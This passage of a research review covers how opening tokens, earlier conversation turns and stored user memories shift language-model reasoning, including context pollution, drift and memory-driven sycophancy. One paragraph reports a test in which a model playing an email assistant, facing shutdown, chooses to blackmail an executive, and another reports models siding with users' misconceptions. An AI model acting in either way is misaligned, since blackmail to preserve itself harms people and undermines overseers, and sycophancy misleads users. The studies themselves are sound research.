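To find out where the first token still matters, Liu and colleagues compared the model's predictions at every position under two different opening words, with the rest of the text unchanged. They measured the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two sets of next-token probabilities and M is their average, then:

JS = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

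Each sum runs over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 when the two predictions are identical and, with natural logarithms, about 0.69 when they share no possible tokens. For example, if only two next tokens are possible, and their probabilities are 60% and 40% after one opening but 40% and 60% after the other, the divergence is 0.02. If the probabilities are 80% and 20% after one opening but 20% and 80% after the other, it is 0.19.

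The first token made almost no difference at most positions. The most sensitive tenth of positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total divergence. Many of these positions came early, but some came much later. The network also tended to give the first token more weight at these positions through attention, the mechanism that lets it draw on earlier tokens.

That is only a correlation, so the researchers blocked attention to the first token at the sensitive positions. On the two sets of mathematics problems, this shrank the difference in length between "First" and "Okay" traces by 51% to 96%. Blocking that attention at every third position had less effect, although it changed many more positions. On programming problems, however, blocking it at every third position shrank the difference more for two of the three models, so the sensitive positions may matter less on those problems.

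In another test, the researchers kept the first token unchanged but, at the sensitive positions, sampled the next word from the probabilities the model would have given after the other opening. Traces that began with "First" became 3.7 to 7.9 times as long, and those that began with "Okay" became 53% to 90% shorter. A small number of word choices can therefore determine how long a model reasons. All three models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, so the same openings might have little effect on models trained differently.

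### Choosing a method too early

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* describes the choice between direct and self-checking reasoning as a fork in the road, and also traces that choice to the opening words. "Okay" and "Alright" usually led distilled models to check and backtrack, while "To" led them to reason directly.

Either style of opening can lead to a wrong answer. Asked to add 66 and 50 in base 7, a distilled Llama model began with "First", lost track of a carried digit and answered 116. When the researchers made it start with "Okay", it checked its work and found the correct answer, 146. But a small Qwen model, asked for the capital of Greece, answered "Athens" after the opening "The" and reasoned its way to "Thessaloniki" after "Okay".

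The paper attributes this to the distilled models' training data, which included both direct and self-checking solutions but didn't indicate why each solution took the approach it did. A model trained on such data may pick up accidental cues instead.

The researchers tested this by training two small models on an artificial task. Each problem listed simple equations, such as n = 10 and m = n + 12, that formed two chains from the same starting variable. The model had to find the value of the variable at the end of one chain. In one version of the training data, the solutions worked forward from the starting variable, so the model had to pick a chain in its first step. In another version, the solutions worked backward from the target variable, so the model didn't have to choose between chains.

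With the backward solutions, the models soon solved nearly every problem. With the forward ones, accuracy on a single try kept improving, but pass@k at large k rose and then fell. The models became very confident in their choice of chain, whether it was right or wrong. Reordering a problem's equations could change which chain they chose.

In a third version, the forward solutions started with a line that named every variable on the path to the target and then chose a chain. After 16 passes through this data, the models solved 93% and 80% of problems on one try and nearly all of them within 32 tries. Writing this line not only gives a reason for the choice but also requires the model to trace the path before it commits to a chain. The result suggests that the models could choose well if they traced the path first.

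The researchers saw the same loss of coverage when they used reinforcement learning on a model that had started with forward solutions, but not when they used it on one that had started with backward solutions. Blind early choices might therefore help explain why Yue and colleagues found that longer reinforcement learning reduced the range of problems a model could solve. Blind choices are much harder to identify in real mathematics data, though.

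Whether the training data show both alternatives for the same problem also matters. The researchers fine-tuned models on school mathematics problems, with half the solutions in words and half in code. When each problem appeared with only one kind of solution, the models increasingly favored one kind for each problem, and pass@k fell at large k. The drop was only slight when each problem appeared with both kinds.

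Heavily trained models could still produce some of the lost solutions. Their pass@k rose when each attempt started with a random choice from the eight most likely first tokens, which the paper takes as a sign that early choices had kept the models from using other strategies. But raising the sampling temperature, which makes every token more random, worked nearly as well by the end of training. After eight training passes, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights solved 73% of problems within eight tries using varied first tokens, and 72% using a higher temperature. Varying the first token had held a six-point advantage after two passes. There is little sign, then, that the first token was the main obstacle to the lost solutions.

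### When the first step is wrong

A bad opening can include a mistake as well as a poor choice of style. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B for each of 60 AIME problems. They defined the first step as everything before the word "Alternatively", so it can be more than a thousand tokens long. They counted the step as correct if the model gave the right answer from that step alone. For the distilled model, traces with an incorrect first step were about 40 percentage points less likely to end in the right answer.

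Differences in difficulty could produce a gap like that by themselves. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard, and that the first step and the final answer are each right 80% of the time on easy problems and 20% of the time on hard ones. Suppose the first step has no effect on the answer to any given problem. Across all the problems, the final answer would still be right 68% of the time after a correct first step and 32% after an incorrect one.

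Liao and colleagues partly allowed for this by grouping problems by how often the model solved them. In the hardest group, where the model's success rate on each problem was between 0% and 33%, the gap was 43 points. Differences in difficulty could account for at most 33 of those points, so at least some of the gap must come from differences between traces on the same problem. Since the prompt is the same, those differences come from random sampling, which makes them good evidence that the opening affects the outcome.

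To isolate the effect of an error, the researchers took the model's own correct solution, removed the sentences that stated the final answer and used the rest as the first step of a new trace. In a second version, they changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared. The distilled model reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the correct number and 28.5% with the wrong one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. However, a nearly complete solution with one wrong number is probably more persuasive than most bad first steps.

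They also built a benchmark of 53 hard problems, each with a wrong first step that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had written. Starting from that step lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7 to 11.4 points compared with starting fresh. The largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, scored 47.2% either way. These drops are much smaller than 40 points, partly because a model that starts fresh on a hard problem will often write a wrong first step of its own.

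If openings predict outcomes, a model can save computation by continuing only the most promising ones. Liao and colleagues generated 64 openings of 512 tokens per problem, scored them with a separate model and continued only the best 16. The most common final answer among those 16 was right about as often as the most common answer among 64 full traces, and the method used less than 30% of the computation.

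### Finding where outcomes diverge

Replacing words at many points in a trace and regenerating the rest can show which words change the final answer to a given problem. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-3.5. At each token of a response, they substituted every alternative with at least a 5% chance of appearing there, generated 30 continuations from each and recorded the final answers.

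One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when the model wrote "Mia" instead of "Robin". Almost every continuation then ended with Mia Sara, who was born in a different year. In other cases, the word or symbol that changed the likely answer was harder to anticipate. On one mathematics problem, it was the choice between an opening bracket and the word "by".

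The share of responses with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flipping task to 63% on a task that involved joining the last letters of names. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance that a response would contain no token that shifted the outcome by roughly 42 percentage points or more, for questions with two possible answers. That chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. They studied only 30 questions per task because each question took about a million tokens.

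Whole sentences are easier to interpret than single tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion weights. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that included it and 100 that started just before it. From the second set, they kept only those in which the model wrote something with a different meaning. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the final answers most. Forced answering had suggested that calculations mattered most. The results may differ because a model that has chosen a plan may carry out the same calculations almost every time.

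In one trace, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which would give 20, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance rose sharply, so the poor opening had not determined the result. Turning points like this are probably more common in the researchers' sample than in general, because they chose problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time.

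A model may also return to an idea after researchers remove it. Macar and colleagues dealt with this by resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace. In their test, a model playing a company's email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sentences about the model's survival were easy to remove, and removing them hardly changed how often it chose blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

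In the same scenario, adding handwritten sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns usually made little difference, but sentences with similar meanings that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects. Most models in Liao's benchmark likewise had to continue from another model's mistake, so the drops in accuracy may understate how much their own mistakes would mislead them.

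Some influences act throughout a reasoning trace rather than at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave a distilled Qwen model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then removed the hint and had the model continue from the opening of each hinted trace. The more of the trace they kept, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hinted traces also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often. The hint had made many small choices slightly more likely to favour the wrong answer, so changing any one choice would usually have done little to correct the answer.

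## How earlier turns in a conversation change later reasoning

In a conversation, the prompt for each new request includes the model's earlier replies. A wrong guess in the first turn can therefore still affect the model's reasoning in the tenth, even after the user gives information showing the guess was wrong.

### The same task, one piece at a time

In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split single-prompt tasks into pieces called shards. The first shard gives the general request and each later one adds a detail. In an example from the 2025 preprint by Laban and colleagues, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then mentions his opponent, his speed, his target and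 the melting one turn at a time.

A model that answers after the fourth shard will probably divide 60 by 20 and say three hours. The user then mentions the melting, which reduces Jay's progress to 12 snowballs an hour, so the right answer is five hours. By then, the prompt already contains the model's argument for three hours.

The researchers ran 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 100 instructions for each of six kinds of task, such as programming, database queries and school mathematics, with another model playing the user. Scores were on average 39% lower when the model received the instruction in shards, one per turn, than when it received the original instruction all at once. This figure is the average of the percentage losses on each task, not a drop of 39 points. When the models received all the shards as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original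 score, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring favoured the conversations, because a model could answer at every turn and got credit for its best attempt.

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the loss to premature answers. The models proposed complete solutions before they had all the facts, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on those solutions in later turns. They also wrote long replies, which tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others, and their replies were 33% longer on average.

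The researchers ran each task ten times to describe the loss. They call the score at the 90th percentile a model's aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles its unreliability. Aptitude fell by 16% in conversation, while unreliability more than doubled. They conclude that the models mainly became less reliable rather than less able.

The distinction between aptitude and unreliability is less informative on tasks with only right and wrong answers. If a model always solves a problem from the full prompt but solves it half the time in conversation, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, whatever caused the failures. The figures do show that the model can often still find a correct solution if it has several tries, as a high pass@k would.

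In a smaller test on more complex instructions, splitting the instruction into just two shards, given over two turns, widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. With eight shards, the gap was 71 points. Always choosing the most probable token did not solve the problem either.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the six tasks with newer models and found that the accuracy loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming.

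Other tests found smaller losses, but they differ in more than the age of the models. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) split questions that require several facts and gave them to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B. The average score fell by 17% when the models relied on their own knowledge and by 11.7% when they could search a set of documents using all the user's messages so far.

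*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) includes results for one of Laban's original tasks, writing database queries. GPT-5.4 mini wrote correct queries 56.1% of the time in conversation and 63.6% of the time when it received the user's messages joined into one. That is a relative loss of about 12%, whereas GPT-4.1 lost nearly half its score in Laban's version of this comparison. However, GPT-4.1 scored much higher with the joined messages (86.5%), so the two test setups probably differed.

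*ToolTurns* (2026) tested models that use tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on second follow-ups. *ToolTurns* cautions that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, partly because the model that graded the answers could not see evidence from earlier tool calls.

Real users also change their minds, which Laban's simulated users never did. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) built conversations in which the user withdraws or replaces some requirements. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. Giving the models a correct statement of the final requirements helped, but their scores stayed below those for a single prompt. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) also found substantial losses across model families. Even the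 newer models named here, such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, are no longer the leading systems, so the size of the gap in the current leading systems is unclear.

### Context pollution

A premature answer does lasting harm only if the model gives it weight later. *Agentic Context Management* expresses this as an inequality:

P(correct reply | user turns, model's replies) < P(correct reply | user turns)

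This is context pollution, and it would not affect an exact Bayesian reasoner, because a model's own replies add no evidence about what the user wants unless the model has looked something up. The inequality describes an average over many tasks, so earlier replies may still help in some conversations.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, looked for this in logs of real conversations between people and chatbots. They tested Qwen3-4B, a distilled Llama model with eight billion weights, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-5.2, and gave each model one of five contexts before the user's new message:

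- the full history
- the user's earlier messages, with a placeholder for each reply
- the user's earlier messages, with a one-sentence summary of each reply
- only the latest exchange
- nothing

GPT-5 then compared the resulting replies with those written from the full history. Short summaries in the history often worked better than full replies, and the latest exchange alone was often enough. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality slightly, while removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

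So much of the history was dispensable partly because 36.4% of the user's later messages could stand alone. Laban's shards all change the same task, so none of them can stand alone. The 39% loss is therefore a poor estimate of how much worse models do in ordinary chats, many of which move from one question to another.

Conversation history can clearly make a model's answer worse when a request resembles an earlier one. In one logged conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data in two dimensions. Three turns later, the user asked for t-SNE instead, another method for the same purpose. The model copied a setting, the Jaccard metric, from its UMAP code into the t-SNE code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when the context did not include its earlier reply.

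To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's replies. It flagged pollution in 104 of them (14.3%), spread over 59 of 150 conversations. In the most common kind (39 cases), GPT-5.2 continued with an earlier task or assumption after the user had changed the instructions. It reused faulty code in 30 cases and repeated false facts in 27. The researchers checked only some of these by hand. The earlier replies came from the original logs, not from GPT-5.2, so the rate measures how the model handles text presented as its own.

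The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, such as passages from Wikipedia, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The checker no longer found pollution in any of the 96 cases in those three categories. The researchers conclude that the content of the replies, not the length of the context, caused the pollution. But the definition of pollution partly guarantees this result, because a model cannot carry over an error from a reply that is no longer there. A better test would measure whether the new replies were correct.

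On Laban's mathematics problems, which do have correct answers, removing the model's replies reversed only part of the drop in performance. Pollution therefore can't fully explain the drop, and some of the difficulty may come from having to combine requirements scattered over several messages.

### Testing the same conversation with and without replies

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested the inequality directly on 48 of the split mathematics problems. Each model worked through every problem twice, once with its own replies in the context and once with only the user's messages. These are the shares that it got right at the final turn:

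| Model | With its own replies | With user messages only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.688 | 0.896 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.854 | 0.958 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.063 | 0.354 |

Across the three models, only the version without replies succeeded in 34 cases, and only the version with replies succeeded in five. The difference for Llama 4 Scout could be due to chance.

The instructions allowed a model to say that it needed more information. With its own replies in the context, Mistral-7B often still said this at the last turn, when it had everything it needed, so premature answers don't explain its failures. It was probably continuing a pattern, since the prompt contained several earlier replies saying the same thing. An earlier reply can therefore do harm even if it was correct at the time.

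As Şenol points out, this design doesn't isolate the content of the replies, because removing them also shortens the prompt and changes the position of the user's messages. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing each of Qwen3-8B's earlier replies with a neutral acknowledgement of the same length. The model's next-token predictions then moved closer to the ones it made when it received the whole task at once. In another test, they added a wrong solution, presented as the assistant's, to mathematics problems that contained all the information the model needed. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. Together, these tests are good evidence that the content of earlier replies matters, at least in this small model.

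In Şenol's second experiment, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each took part in 30 conversations of 100 turns. The user reported changes to something like a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and asked one question per turn. When given the full history, all three models answered about 60% of the first five questions correctly, but only about 10% of those after turn 20.

For comparison, the same models received only the new message and a summary of the current state, such as how many crates each warehouse held, instead of the full history. A program calculated the summary, so it was always correct. With the summary, accuracy was 65% to 71% between turns 21 and 100. Harder questions did not cause the decline with full history, because it also occurred in conversations where the questions stayed easy.

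That difference is weak evidence of how much context pollution alone matters, because the summary removed the model's replies but also shortened the prompt and included the results of all the earlier bookkeeping. Şenol did not test the user's messages alone over 100 turns, so the share of the loss caused by the replies is unknown. The models tested were also fairly weak. Şenol excluded Gemma 4 31B because even the hardest questions were too easy for it in preliminary single-question tests.

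The failures were hard to notice from the replies alone. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, repeated samples of its reasoning became slightly more alike. A model with the wrong stock level can reason from it consistently, so agreement among its replies is weak evidence that they are correct.

### Do errors grow without limit?

A long conversation might deteriorate if errors lead to more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of feedback in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using artificial tasks with many steps. According to Şenol, they found that models condition on their own earlier errors. Huang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that larger models are no less prone to this.

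Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift can nevertheless level off. They had Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2 7B play customers with set goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. At each turn, they compared the model's next-token predictions with GPT-4.1's on the same conversation, using a measure called the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical. Over about ten turns, the divergence stayed within a fairly narrow band and did not keep rising. They describe it like this:

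next divergence = current divergence + systematic change + random variation − effect of reminders

An equilibrium is a level at which the divergence stays the same on average. The researchers estimated it by fitting a line, a + bD, that predicts the change at each turn from the current divergence, D. The predicted change is zero at D = −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 with reminders of the customer's goal at the fourth and seventh turns.

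The paper interprets a negative b as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal. But random variation around a fixed level would also produce a negative b, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one. The results are therefore better evidence of a plateau than of a force that causes it. Distance is also measured from GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation, so an error that both models made would not show up.

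Drift that levels off is compatible with models that condition on their errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model errs 5% of the time after a correct reply and 40% of the time after a wrong one. If e is its long-run error rate, then:

e = 0.05 × (1 − e) + 0.40 × e

This gives an error rate of about 7.7%. Errors make further errors more likely, but the model recovers often enough to prevent a collapse.

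Now suppose that every answer builds on the previous one, as with a running total, and the model never goes back to check. One error then makes all the later totals wrong, and reminding the model of its goal would do little to correct them. With a 5% chance of a new error per turn, the total has a 36% chance of still being right after 20 turns and less than 1% after 100. This may be part of the reason Şenol's models did so badly on stock levels and budgets while Dongre's measure stayed flat.

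### When the model needs the history

Removing a model's replies can also remove something the user is referring to. In one of Huang's examples, a user asks for references, then writes that the second one isn't working. The model can't tell which reference that is without its earlier reply. Many corrections also depend on the earlier reply, because users point out what is wrong with it without repeating it. *Agentic Context Management* calls such messages referential, as opposed to self-contained.

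Removing the assistant's earlier turns can make an agent that uses tools fail every task. The paper tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 as customer-service agents that run checks to solve telephone problems. With the full history, they solved 68% to 79% of the cases. Without the assistant's turns, they solved none in 170 scored runs. Only those turns contained the results of the checks, so the agents kept repeating the same checks until they ran out of steps. The inequality reverses here because the assistant's turns contain evidence that the user never supplied.

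### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedies repeat what the user has said and leave the model's earlier replies in place. When Laban's simulated user restated all earlier requirements at every turn, results improved by 15% to 20% but stayed below those for a single prompt. Warning the model that it might receive the task in pieces improved results by only about 1%. Laban and colleagues recommend that chatbot users collect all their requirements in one message and start a new conversation with it.

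*Agentic Context Management* compared several ways of changing the context. These are the results for GPT-5.4 mini on all 107 database tasks:

| What the model received | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full history | 56.1% |
| Faithful summary of the history | 53.3% |
| User's messages joined into one | 63.6% |
| User's messages, without the replies | 69.2% |
| Requirements rebuilt from the user's messages | 75.7% |

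The summary did not help, because it preserved the model's mistakes along with everything else. None of 340 summaries identified an error in an earlier reply. Huang and colleagues had better results with summaries, but theirs were one sentence long and probably left out most of the details that could mislead the model. Their study also measured which reply a judge preferred in real chats, rather than whether a database query worked.

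*MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) proposes condensing the conversation history in the background, mainly to save space and reduce cost. A reimplementation in *Agentic Context Management* scored 60.7% on the database tasks, but it changed the context in only six of the 107 conversations. It waits until a conversation reaches a certain length, and by then an early wrong guess may already have affected the model's reasoning.

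In the last method in the table, a second model writes a list of requirements using only the user's messages, then checks the earlier replies against the list. If it finds a problem, the system replaces the conversation with the list and any earlier work that passed.

Hiding the replies during the first step was essential. When the second model could read them while writing the list, the accuracy of a related version of the method fell from 80% to 40% on mathematics and from 53% to 11% on programming. These were single runs on small sets of hard problems, but the drops are large. They suggest that an independent reviewer can adopt a wrong assumption if it reads the reply that contains it.

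The method was less useful when the history mattered more. In the customer-service test, no version of it did better than using the full history. In real chats, GPT-5 mini, acting as the judge, usually picked the method's replies, but in one check three other judges picked the replies written from the user's messages alone.

Huang and colleagues tried a more selective approach, using a classifier to decide at each turn whether to keep the model's replies. This retained more than 99% of the performance of full history but still used 87% of the tokens. Because the classifier removes so little, it avoids most of the harm from deleting something important.

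Lin and colleagues instead trained the model to give the same answer however the user supplies the information. They used two copies of Qwen3-8B. The teacher, whose weights stayed fixed, received the whole task in one prompt. The student received the conversation, including its own earlier replies, and wrote a final answer. At each token of that answer, training adjusted the student to reduce:

divergence(student's prediction given the conversation, teacher's prediction given the full prompt)

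The teacher has no information that the student lacks, so the method transfers an ability the model already has to a setting where it often fails. Accuracy on split math problems rose from 65.9% to 82.5%, while accuracy with the full prompt stayed at 90.2%. With a wrong solution added to the context, the trained model scored 89.3% and the original model scored 33.0%.

The training used only mathematics, but the average score on five other kinds of split task rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Part of that gain probably has little to do with the teacher, because ordinary fine-tuning on final answers from the same conversations raised the average to 46.1, although it did not improve results on the split mathematics problems. The new method raised the mathematics score of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by less than two points.

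A model that learns to disregard its earlier replies might also disregard useful ones. Lin and colleagues tested this once, on problems that required a result from an earlier reply, and found no loss of accuracy, but they did not test it in natural conversations. Their method also applies only to the final answer, so it doesn't teach a model to ask for missing information before guessing.

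## How stored facts about a user change reasoning in new sessions

A new session normally starts without the earlier conversation, so the model's old replies can't mislead it. Stored memory puts part of that conversation back. If an assistant has saved a note that the user is vegetarian, and the user asks for dinner ideas a month later, the note changes the prompt, so the model is likely to reason differently than it would for a stranger. Memory is meant to have this effect on requests for recipes, but there is dispute about questions where the note should make no difference.

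### How a remark gets into a later prompt

Xiang, Chen and colleagues describe the usual process in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026):

1. **Extraction:** a language model reads a conversation and writes short statements about the user.
2. **Storage:** software saves the statements, and may merge them with older ones or replace those.
3. **Retrieval:** when a new request arrives, software selects the stored statements closest to it in meaning.
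4. **Insertion:** software adds the selected statements to the prompt.

Each step can lose information. Suppose a user says that antibiotics will clear up their cold, and the assistant explains that colds are viral. An extractor that reads only the user's messages might save "User believes antibiotics cure colds", which accurately records what the user said but omits the assistant's correction.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how two chatbots handled memory, based on 2025 sources that may be out of date. ChatGPT could save a memory after any turn, while Claude extracted memories at the end of a session. System prompts obtained by outsiders suggest that such products usually skipped retrieval and inserted the same list of memories at the start of every conversation, whatever its topic.

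### Comparing reasoning when there is no right answer

*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether stored facts about a user change a model's reasoning when it gives advice that can't be marked right or wrong. The researchers collected 422 questions about careers, money, ethics and everyday dilemmas, such as how to tell a balding man tactfully that he would do better to shave his head. Each question involves a trade-off, and they were selected so that the answer should not depend on who is asking.

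The researchers asked a model each question on its own, then again with a line about the user before it, such as "I use a wheelchair" or "I have a PhD". These lines covered ten kinds of attribute, including age, occupation and disability. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning in separate steps before the answer. Another model, Qwen3-235B, then labelled each step with the value it mainly expressed, choosing from 11 categories such as social equity, efficiency and emotional connection.

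The alignment score compares the sequences with and without memory:

drift = fewest possible mismatched pairs / number of steps in the longer trace

Dynamic time warping pairs the steps of both traces in order. Every step must be included, but one step can pair with several neighbouring steps in the other trace. A score of 0 means the same values appear in the same order, ignoring immediate repeats. The highest possible score is 1.

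Here is an invented example:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | Safety | Fairness | Efficiency | |
| With memory | Safety | Safety | Emotional connection | Efficiency |

The "safety" step in the first trace matches both "safety" steps in the second, and the two "efficiency" steps match. Only "fairness" and "emotional connection" don't match, so one pair in four differs and the drift is 0.25. If the second trace had instead contained the first trace's three values in reverse order, two of the three pairs would differ and the drift would be 2/3. Fang and colleagues also used a measure that gives more weight to how often each value appears. The two measures ranked the kinds of added text almost identically.

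### How much the reasoning drifted

A model rarely writes the same trace twice for the same question, so some drift occurs even without memory. The researchers measured this background level and ran two controls. Empty additions such as "Uh," or a blank line raised drift by 11% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2% in Qwen3-4B, and neither increase was statistically significant. Descriptions of major life events, such as a bereavement or a serious illness, raised it by 78% and 23%, respectively. Facts about the user raised drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by roughly 30% to 50%.

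The team then tested how facts about the user affected four models. The effect size in this table is the increase in drift divided by its usual spread. The last column converts the effect size into a more intuitive figure, assuming the scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Model | Effect size across the ten attributes | Chance that a trace with memory drifts further than one without |
|---|---|---|
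| Qwen3-4B | 0.75–0.98 | 70–76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77–0.90 | 71–74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37–0.49 | 60–64% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.35–0.49 | 60–64% |

If memory had no effect, every value in the last column would be 50%. Every attribute had a statistically significant effect on every model, and statements about being transgender or disabled tended to have the largest effects. Fang and colleagues call the effects medium to large, but those for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B are slightly below medium by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

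The controls can't show whether facts about the user matter more than any other stray sentence would, because "Uh," contains no information. A line about the weather would have been a better comparison. The wording also makes the facts look relevant, since a listener will reasonably assume that someone who opens a question with "I am a teenager" mentioned it for a reason. A note under a heading such as "saved memories" might have less influence.

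The labels are another weak point. In detailed checks, pairs of labelling models agreed on 75% to 80% of steps. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a neighbour if her African children were adopted, and the stored memory is that the user is conventionally attractive. In both traces, the model reasons that the question was sensitive and could seem intrusive. Yet the labeller assigned all three steps to cultural respect in one trace and to emotional connection in the other, which produces the maximum drift score. The answer changed from "yes" to "not necessarily", but the written reasoning changed much less than the score suggests.

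The main limitation of DRIFTLENS is that it measures only the reasoning a model writes out. A model may mention a stored fact that had no effect on its answer, or leave out one that did. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure the model's hidden computation.

### Training models to resist drift

Fang and colleagues tried two ways to reduce drift in three small models. One was reinforcement learning that rewarded traces whose values matched those of a good answer written without memory. The other was preference training on pairs of answers, where the better answer described the user's attribute as irrelevant and was not influenced by it. The table shows the version of each model with the least drift. The MMLU scores come from a subset of that multiple-choice test, and instruction following is the share of prompts on which the model met every instruction.

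| Model | Drift | Method | GSM8K | MMLU | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.309 → 0.186 | Reinforcement learning | 44.9% → 50.8% | 55.3% → 50.0% | 19.0% → 17.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.242 → 0.204 | Preference training | 93.9% → 95.0% | 94.2% → 95.2% | 52.9% → 46.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.249 → 0.215 | Reinforcement learning | 83.4% → 81.1% | 90.9% → 90.9% | 28.7% → 26.1% |

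Neither method was best for every model, and these three versions all became worse at following instructions. Part of the reduction came from neater formatting. When the researchers rewarded Qwen3-4B only for low drift, its score fell by at most 0.007, compared with 0.018 when they also rewarded it for laying out its steps properly.

After reinforcement learning, Phi-4-mini's drift score fell, but human raters judged that the user's attribute distracted it more often than before, by about 15 percentage points. A model can apparently learn to produce the expected sequence of values while the irrelevant fact still influences what it writes.

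### When the question has a right answer

Some of the same researchers had already tested models on questions with accepted answers. In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. A typical item asks what Kevin is most likely to feel when he gets an unexpected promotion. The questions are about other people, so a profile of the user shouldn't affect the answers. The team removed items where annotators thought it might.

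Adding a profile significantly changed the accuracy of 11 models, nearly always lowering it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77% when the user was disadvantaged. One small model, GPT-OSS 20B, improved from 64% to about 70%. Only 33 questions remained, so a single answer changed a score by three percentage points, and most of the models are now old. But these results show that an irrelevant profile can change both a model's answer and the reasons it writes.

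Profiles can also contain the user's opinions, which creates a risk of sycophancy. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested this with a benchmark called MIST. They simulated conversations in which a user expresses a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morality. The model then answered a related multiple-choice question, either with the full conversation in its prompt or with notes that one of three commercial memory systems had extracted. The researchers measured:

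sycophancy = P(model picks the user's wrong option | it was right with no context)

These are the rates for GPT-5.2:

| Context | Science and medicine | Morality |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

Memory raised the rate of sycophancy in both areas, but the effect on science and medicine was small in absolute terms. On the moral questions, which had two options, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 90% with the full conversation to 56% with Mem0, and the other four models also became more sycophantic with memory. The right answers came from cases on which most people had agreed, but a model with a note about a user's moral views might interpret a question as being about what follows from those views. Some of these errors would then be less serious than they look.

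### Does the fault lie in extraction or in use?

Bensal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to extraction, the step that turns a conversation into stored notes. Mem0 kept an average of only 1.3 short notes from each moral conversation, and the sycophancy rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or criticized it (42.1%). With Zep, whose notes seem to retain more of the assistant's side, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0 fell to 6.9%.

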